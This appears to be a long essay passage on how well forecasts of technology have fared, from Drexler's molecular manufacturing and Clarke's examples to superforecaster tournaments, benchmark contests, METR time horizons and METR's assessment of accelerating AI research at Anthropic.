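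In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler made a more radical proposal for molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by putting molecules exactly where they were wanted. Living cells already contain molecular machines that assemble proteins, so some version of the idea works. Drexler argued that physical law also allows much more general machines. The chemist Richard Smalley replied that mechanical fingers would be too large and sticky to place individual atoms. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve, and favored funding experiments that could test the theory.

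Nobody had built Drexler's general-purpose machines by 2025. Few people had tried, so this is weak evidence about whether they are possible. But anyone who concluded from the physics that they would soon arrive was mistaken. Similarly, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century theory of a programmable computer was right about what such a machine could do, but it could not be used to predict how long building one would take. Engineers of the time could not make the parts accurately enough, and programmable computers became practical only in the 1940s, a hundred years later.

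### Failures of nerve and of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected mistaken dismissals of new technology in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). One of the two kinds he identified is the "failure of nerve", in which someone has all the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. Newcomb is one of his examples, because the means of flight were already available. Fabius Maximus' website post *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints the chapter on these failures.

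In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at takeoff for each pound it carried to the Moon and back. Arthur C. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton with the fuels of his own day. Better calculations had already been in print for years when Campbell made his. His mathematics was correct, but he assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity.

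A "failure of imagination" happens when someone reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for undiscovered ones. In the next chapter, which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints, Clarke gives the example of the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. A few decades later, astronomers were determining it from starlight. Clarke also counts Rutherford as an example, because nobody knew about fission in 1933.

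The two failures need different remedies. Campbell could have avoided his by checking his assumptions against earlier work, but that would not have helped Rutherford. Clarke himself says that no scientist could have predicted fission, so someone in Rutherford's position can at most reserve some probability for the unknown.

Clarke went further and claimed that anything theoretically possible will be achieved if people want it enough. No observation could refute this, because a believer can always say that people did not want fusion power or molecular manufacturing enough. He was more careful about dates. In extracts from a later edition, posted in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025), he writes that whether something takes ten years or ten thousand makes no difference to his inquiry. In a novel he wrote in 1947, he correctly gave 1959 as the year a rocket would first hit the Moon, but he put crewed satellites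 in 1970 and a Moon landing in 1978, each nine years too late. He also did not expect people to reach the Moon and then stop going. His examples are therefore good evidence against hasty claims of impossibility, but they don't help much in predicting whether a machine will arrive by 2027.

### Why there may be no warning

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses flight and fission to argue that the public, and even most experts, may have no clear warning before AGI arrives. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that the main purpose of a fire alarm is to let people react without looking foolish. He expects no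 sign of approaching AGI to serve that purpose, because every sign will be open to dispute.

Yudkowsky cites cases in which even the inventors did not foresee their own success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. According to Yudkowsky, people say a technology is decades away when they cannot see how to build it, and a technology two years away feels much the same as one fifty years away. They also judge the difficulty by their present tools, as Rutherford did when physicists could split atoms only by bombardment.

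Outsiders are in a worse position, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know. People can also be slow to recognize an invention's importance. When The Popular Science Monthly (1904) published a survey of aeronautics by the engineer Octave Chanute, three months after the Wrights flew, the importance of their achievement was still not widely appreciated.

In terms of Bayes' rule, Yudkowsky claims that an expert's "decades away" has a likelihood ratio close to 1. His two cases show that experts sometimes say it just before success, but the ratio also depends on how often they say it when success is decades off. If they say it in 60% of cases where the technology is less than five years away and in 95% of other cases, hearing it would lower a 5% chance of arrival within five years to 3.2%. Yudkowsky concedes that people who said "decades" about flight were often right. His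 cases give good reason not to be reassured by such statements, but they can't show that the statements are worthless as evidence.

Fission also fits his argument less well than flight does. The neutron measurements of March 1939 were a clear sign to the physicists involved, and by August Szilard had persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi had stopped doubting well before the reactor ran. The people who had no warning were mainly outsiders, partly because the physicists stopped publishing.

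Yudkowsky also describes a useful test of confident experts. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was far off, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered, both hesitantly. Anyone with a model good enough to rule out AGI for decades should be able to rule out a much smaller achievement within two years.

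### A biased sample

The main objection to arguing from such cases is that people remember them because they are surprising. Suppose experts dismiss 100 proposed inventions, of which 90 never work and 10 do. A book about mistaken experts will include only the 10, so its readers will think the experts were always wrong when they were right 90% of the time. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) pointed out that AI seemed to have the opposite history, since it had been described as ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive.

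Newcomb's famous essay contains a correct dismissal that has been forgotten. He warned inventors not to try to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell, because no known material could withstand the pressure, and nobody has flown such a balloon since. He also noticed that forecasts can fail in the other direction. He thought a wise person asked in 1800 to imagine the coming century would probably have included flying machines, but not the railway, the telegraph or the telephone.

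Skeptics can make one-sided lists too. To show that their forecasts deserve trust, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention that one of them correctly doubted both the original Hyperloop design, which called for trains in near-vacuum tubes, and the promise of fully driverless cars by 2021. They admit that some of their other predictions turned out less well. Even the success with cars is debatable, because Waymo opened a small driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

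The best remedy is to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* does this for harm by counting every recorded event since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. There were 11, all wars, famines or epidemics, and none was caused by a new technology. This record is a good reason to doubt that novelty alone makes a technology catastrophic, but it is less informative about a technology that resembles the things that did kill people. The essay argues that AI resembles them because it can copy itself and may seek power.

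### Forecasting costs from past costs

Statistical studies can apply the same idea to technological progress. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then forecast later costs from each point in the past, using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

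Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost in some year, then

next year's y = this year's y + μ + a random shock

where μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs are falling. A forecaster who instead fits a straight line assumes that costs will return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk they do not return, so each shock permanently moves the starting point for later years, and the forecast gets less certain the further ahead it looks.

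We can calculate how quickly the uncertainty grows. If the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, then

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ inside the brackets comes from the shocks still to come. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which does more damage the longer the forecaster extends it. (The formula leaves out a correction for having to estimate K as well.)

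| Years ahead | Typical error, using 5 yearly changes | Typical error, using 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 K | 1.0 K |
| 5 | 3.2 K | 2.6 K |
| 10 | 5.5 K | 4.0 K |
| 20 | 10 K | 6.7 K |

If yearly shocks are about 10%, a 20-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 2.7 with the shorter record and about 2 with the longer one.

Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five yearly changes to get as many tests as possible. This gave them 8,212 forecasts, and they analyzed the 6,391 that looked up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicted, because years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another. After they added one parameter for this effect, the model matched the size of the errors well at nearly all horizons. They had chosen the parameter to fit those same errors, but a single number could easily have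 failed to fit all 20 horizons.

They then forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, to 82 cents per watt. Their estimates imply a median price of about 15 cents in 2030, a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.18, and a 5% chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013. By 2024 panels were selling for roughly 10 cents per watt, already below the median for 2030 but well within the 95% range.

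A radical empiricist can accept this kind of forecast. The model includes almost nothing about how solar panels work, but thousands of tests on other technologies show how far to trust it. The tests involve some selection, however. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, and so left out nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out.

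*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from surveys of experts, and others from models that extended past trends over time or with growing production. The models' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs much more often. Both approaches usually underestimated progress.

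Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that for decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Overconfidence explains the experts' poor results better than pessimism does, since their ranges so often missed the outcome. Where a long cost record exists, a forecaster should start from the trend and require good evidence before departing from it.

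### Sudden advances

A steady average can hide sudden jumps, which may matter most to someone forecasting a transformative technology. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them, so the share among all trends is probably lower.

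M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used a more systematic sample of about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogs. They tracked capabilities such as memory speed and defined the frontier as roughly the best 1% of products. They counted a year as an advance if the frontier improved by more than about 26%. Among the 29 capabilities they studied in detail, 49 of the 63 episodes of rapid progress lasted a single year. In the three-year periods that began with an advance, an average of 79% of the improvement came in the first year.

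M'Hamdi and Jeong then used 204 capabilities to test whether anyone could have predicted the advances. Their simpler model had four inputs, all describing the frontier's history. A larger model added 20 market indicators, such as the number of new products and the competition between manufacturers. Economists think that demand and competition influence which improvements companies pursue, so these indicators could reasonably be expected to help. For each of 19 test years from 2005 to 2023, M'Hamdi and Jeong fitted both models only to data from earlier years and then made forecasts. Each model produced 2,393 predictions in total.

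The added indicators made the forecasts worse. In 15 of the 19 years, the larger model ranked capabilities less accurately by how likely they were to advance. It was also overconfident. Capabilities it gave a 30% to 40% chance of advancing did so only 10% of the time.

Even the simpler model was not very good, with an average Brier score of 0.098. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, or about 11%, and someone who had known that rate and forecast it every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.0975. The frontier's history gave some indication which capabilities were more likely to advance, but the model's probabilities were no more accurate than the overall rate.

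This result is a problem for people who want to update on all relevant evidence. Bayes' rule can't make a forecast worse on average if the likelihoods are right, but the researchers had to estimate the importance of 24 inputs from a small number of advances. Relevant evidence can make a forecast worse if nobody knows how much weight to give it. The indicators also left out prices and sales, so better data on demand might have helped.

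### Technologies that do not exist yet

These statistical studies all cover technologies that already exist. A random walk forecast has to start from a known cost, and nuclear electricity in 1933 and airline tickets in 1903 had no cost history. Inventions such as Babbage's computer or Drexler's machines have no price record until someone can build them. The studies therefore show that people can forecast how quickly a working technology will get cheaper, with known errors, but not that they can forecast when a new one will first work.

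Testing that requires a list of predicted inventions written down in advance, including the ones that failed. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published such a list in 1967, with 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to grade it in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The panel judged that fewer than half of the predictions had come true in time. The share was about 80% for computing and communications, where Albright thought steady trends in hardware had made forecasting easier.

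Albright's result is far better than random guessing would produce, but much worse than "very likely" implies. Many of the items were improvements to existing things, and the experts had to decide what counted as success when a prediction was vague. The result gives some support to theories that rest on a measured trend, but a single list with one deadline cannot show how well anyone forecasts a technology as unusual as flight was in 1903.

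## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Since 2021, many people have forecast AI progress with explicit numbers and deadlines, and enough deadlines have passed to compare the forecasters. This is a better test than the list Albright's panel graded, because several groups answered the same questions. Most of the questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems.

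### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and specialists then discussed the questions in separate groups and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for further debate. Finally, everyone saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups and could revise once more.

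The organizers could not reward a correct forecast of extinction, so they offered money for accurate forecasts on questions resolving in 2024 and 2030, for predicting what other participants would say, and for persuasive arguments.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

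*A catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people. The last row compares superforecasters with AI specialists.*

Astral Codex Ten points out that the two groups gave similar answers where they had a clear record to extrapolate from, such as how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, most of all about AI.

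Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because forecasts for 2100 would not be checked soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Their explanation may be right, but persistent disagreement alone doesn't prove bias, since Bayesians with very different priors can also continue to disagree widely.

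Participants gave more ordinary explanations for why the debate changed few minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, said that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that nobody he met seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning. Others complained, in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, that replies in the written threads could take more than a week. Better conversations might have helped, although the smaller 2023 study, which used video calls and longer arguments about AI alone, hardly changed anyone's mind either.

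The specialists may also have been an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. The specialists also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%.

Estimates of very low probabilities also depend heavily on how people are asked for them. When the Institute surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

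### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to four results in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
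| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Dividing the specialists' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio in the specialists' favor, which is 3.7 for the Olympiad. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this is valid only if the results were independent. The same improvements in language models raised all four, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than one alone.

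Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from specialists. The specialists were further off on both questions, so their better results on AI may reflect general optimism about technology more than expertise.

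Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

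The organizers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, many about events that nearly everyone considered unlikely, luck could easily hide a modest relationship. Still, these scores don't support the claim that better forecasters give lower, or higher, estimates of extinction risk.

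### Contests on benchmark scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had started a narrower contest in 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict benchmark scores for June 30 of each of the next four years. They expected the best system to score 12.7% on MATH in 2022, and it scored 50.3%. Steinhardt and experts he had talked to had also expected slower progress, so in July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for the following year.

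Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the ranges he had given. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), he judged the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus slightly better than himself, followed by the tournament's AI specialists, its superforecasters, and Hypermind. The ranking is rough, since it rests on two benchmarks and the tournament had asked about 2024 instead of 2023, but some of the errors are clear. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, and it passed that level a year early. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

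Steinhardt had also written down his reasoning, so he could later check it against what happened. He had looked at the overall trend, then listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as better prompts and more training on mathematics, and guessed that together they could easily add 14 percentage points. The actual gain was about 18. Afterward he attributed most of it to a larger, better-trained model and to training on worked solutions. He had considered most of the sources but forgot that future models would also learn from more data. This kind of theory can work well a year ahead because each improvement it considers is a small change to an existing system.

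A survey on AI progress in 2025 attracted forecasters who expected very fast progress. Half of its 421 respondents thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were good, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was slightly too high for one programming benchmark and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity benchmark.

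The forecasters did worse on questions outside the benchmarks. Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

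### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from more groups in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public most underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, AI experts did better, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic.

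Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but he still usually underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI agents would be 80% reliable on tasks that take a human three hours. Agents reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which looked about right in October.

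Mathematics produced the largest error. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed that answering hard questions with known answers would be much easier than finding new ideas.

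Company leaders do well in the comparison, but Todd's standard is generous. He says a reader would have done well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. A threefold delay matters little for a six-month promise, but it would mean that a machine promised in three years took nine. The comparison also covers only one period of unusually fast progress, when anyone inclined to forecast higher numbers would have scored better, whatever their reasons.

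### A scenario and a public argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published a story called *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He asked what people could do with existing language models, took the most obvious next step, and repeated this for each year. He also extrapolated the recent growth in model size. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the story's predictions and found that 7 out of 9 were completely correct for 2022, 5 out of 10 for 2023, and 7 out of 16 for 2024.

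Kokotajlo discussed the story in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had correctly predicted that chatbots would earn large revenues and that developers would then make models work longer on each answer, check their own work and operate as agents. He was also right that AI would have no visible effect on economic growth by 2026. But he expected developers to train agents on games such as *Diplomacy*, and they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse.

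His largest errors were about society, and he knew less about what parties and governments would do with language models than about how engineers would improve them. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and censorship to drive political groups onto entirely separate versions of the internet. Neither the flood nor the separation went nearly as far as he had feared, though he says that nobody has good data on the propaganda.

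The story is impressive, but people chose to grade it partly because it had turned out well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, is a fairer test because people knew about it before the results came in. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, something the scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18. Revenue, however, grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

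In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker discussed less formal predictions in an exchange of open letters. Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing until it exceeds the human level, because every system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied partly by reviewing their earlier statements. In 2022, the language model GPT-3 failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if there were two and someone adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. In 2023, Pinker noted that chatbots could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

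Alexander was right about what larger models would do. Some measures of AI progress also improved exponentially. Williams reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. But Alexander selected these statements to criticize Pinker, and neither gave probabilities, so their forecasts can't be scored. Pinker could also be right that AI is less dangerous than Alexander thinks, even if he was wrong about chatbots.

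### Three methods

Williams concludes that the record on capabilities seems to favor people who expect superintelligence soon over many of their critics. Because the forecasters used at least three methods (reasoning from how AI works, extending a measured trend, and assuming that little would change), this record does not by itself show that theory beat evidence.

| Question | Method that came closest |
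|---|---|
| Unlikely events in the 2022 tournament | Little change |
| Effect of AI on economic output and jobs by late 2026 | Little change |
| Americans' concern about technology in 2025 | Little change |
| Most benchmark scores in 2025 | Recent trend |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | Recent trend, but still too low |
| The move from chatbots to agents, forecast in 2021 | Reasoning from how AI works |
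| MATH score in 2022 | None |

These labels are partly guesswork, because forecasters seldom explain their methods and often mix them. Even so, the scores in the table are hard to read as a contest between Bayesians and radical empiricists. People who expected AI to stay roughly as it was were ignoring years of measurements that showed it improving quickly, though they may have felt more empirical than those who expected rapid progress. A radical empiricist should have extrapolated from those measurements, and would then have beaten most superforecasters on the benchmarks without any theory of intelligence.

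The same person would have had to decide which measurements to extend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last. He often forecast a number halfway between the old and new trends, which turned out too low. Many respondents to Epoch AI's survey assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew nearly fivefold. No trend in the MATH scores would have predicted their jump from 7% to 50% in 2022.

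Theory-based forecasts did best when they stayed close to existing systems, as in Steinhardt's list and Kokotajlo's next steps. Forecasters could use theory to predict what kind of improvement was coming, which a trend line doesn't show. There is less evidence on how well theory predicts over longer periods, and the results for Cotra's model were mixed.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Accurate benchmark forecasts would support someone's views about catastrophe only if people with different views had made different forecasts, and mostly they hadn't. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than people who expected it later, so neither the tournament nor the survey favors one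 side.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the specialists did, so perhaps they should raise their estimates of the danger. When the organizers asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, which shows how large that increase might be. It was still only a third of the AI specialists' estimate without that assumption. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do, which the benchmarks in these contests didn't measure.

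Benchmark problems are also tidier than the work they represent. A test of AI research, for example, gives quick feedback on one task at a time, while real researchers work on millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a system can do, whether organizations use it, and how society changes. By 2026 forecasters had underestimated what systems could do and AI companies' revenue, a rough measure of use. Those who expected little effect on the whole economy had so far been right.

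Very few scored forecasts concern harm, and those few have erred in both directions. Kokotajlo expected more propaganda than people have found. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its own rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Forecasts of extinction will never have a useful score. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favor the superforecasters' 0.38% over the specialists' 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

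## What each approach now predicts for AI

The forecasting contests on benchmarks mostly covered the next year or two. Forecasts that AI will replace researchers, or make the economy grow several times as fast, extrapolate from similar measurements to machines far more capable than any that exist. Bayesians and radical empiricists can start from the same data, but they disagree about how far to extrapolate from it.

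### METR's time horizons

Ordinary benchmarks track progress poorly over many years because once models get nearly everything right, researchers need a harder test, and its scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR instead measured every task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. The original tasks ranged from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems on which experts spend eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

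METR gives a model these tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k reflects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of roughly 16 hours in spring 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, though METR warned that measurements at that length are noisy. The same model managed tasks of about four hours 80% of the time. Those two figures fit a k of 1, and the same curve would put 99% reliability at only about ten minutes.

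According to the newsletter Understanding AI, time horizons grew from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours (range 5 to 66) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, half the long-run figure of seven. Growing from 16 hours to 2,000, about a working year, requires seven doublings, which would take about four years at the long-run rate or two at the recent one.

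Forecasters also have to decide how long a horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this was unclear, as was whether any finite horizon would be enough. A few months earlier, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster had cut the required horizon from three years to one as a matter of judgment. That removes 1.6 doublings, which at the project's estimated doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months makes the predicted date six or seven months earlier without any change in what AI can do. The forecast therefore combines a measured horizon with theoretical assumptions about the length required and the continuation of the trend.

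The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, wants forecasters to become "AI empiricists" who look at real work instead of benchmarks. Using the companies' own records, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows a project may need only a tenth of the time that a generally skilled programmer would. That could explain most of the difference, but the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times longer.

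The choice of 80% matters too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. By METR's usual standard of 50%, the same agents handle tasks of an hour or more. Naam's stronger point is that growth has been slow. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than one doubling every four months. At that rate, a 33-fold gap would take only 20 months to close, because it is about five doublings. June to October is a short record, but a radical empiricist should want more evidence of this kind.

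METR has also tested AI research more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR let six AI models try to improve an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 for each run. The best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, and two older ones made no real progress. These results were weaker than the long horizons might suggest, but newer models have come out since.

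### A doubling at one company

The NanoGPT result from July makes METR's November assessment of Anthropic more surprising. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained them, and surveys of its staff. METR also conducted about 15 interviews and wrote a report of around 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

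The main published measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and METR got the higher figure by including newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR was less certain of its overall estimate that the pace had doubled, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

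METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but the claim that AI caused about 80% of it is a judgment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered this very weak evidence because the answers came from informal polls and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Thomas Kwa of METR modeled how a large rise in code output can produce a much smaller rise in research. If half of a researcher's work is not coding, and AI cannot speed up that half, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output.

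Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could say only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The redacted material included METR's analysis of what might hold progress back. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the project and it was not confident in that conclusion.

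A Bayesian can update on METR's conclusions without seeing all the evidence, by allowing for the chance that METR is wrong. Suppose someone gave a 15% chance that automated researchers would arrive in 2027. If a doubling of the pace had a 50% chance of appearing in that case and a 10% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 5 and the probability rises to 47%. If the 10% should be 25%, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 26%.

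Some evidence supports the higher figure for a false alarm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace without automated researchers. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR itself warned that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually low and that the index favors tasks with answers that are easy to check.

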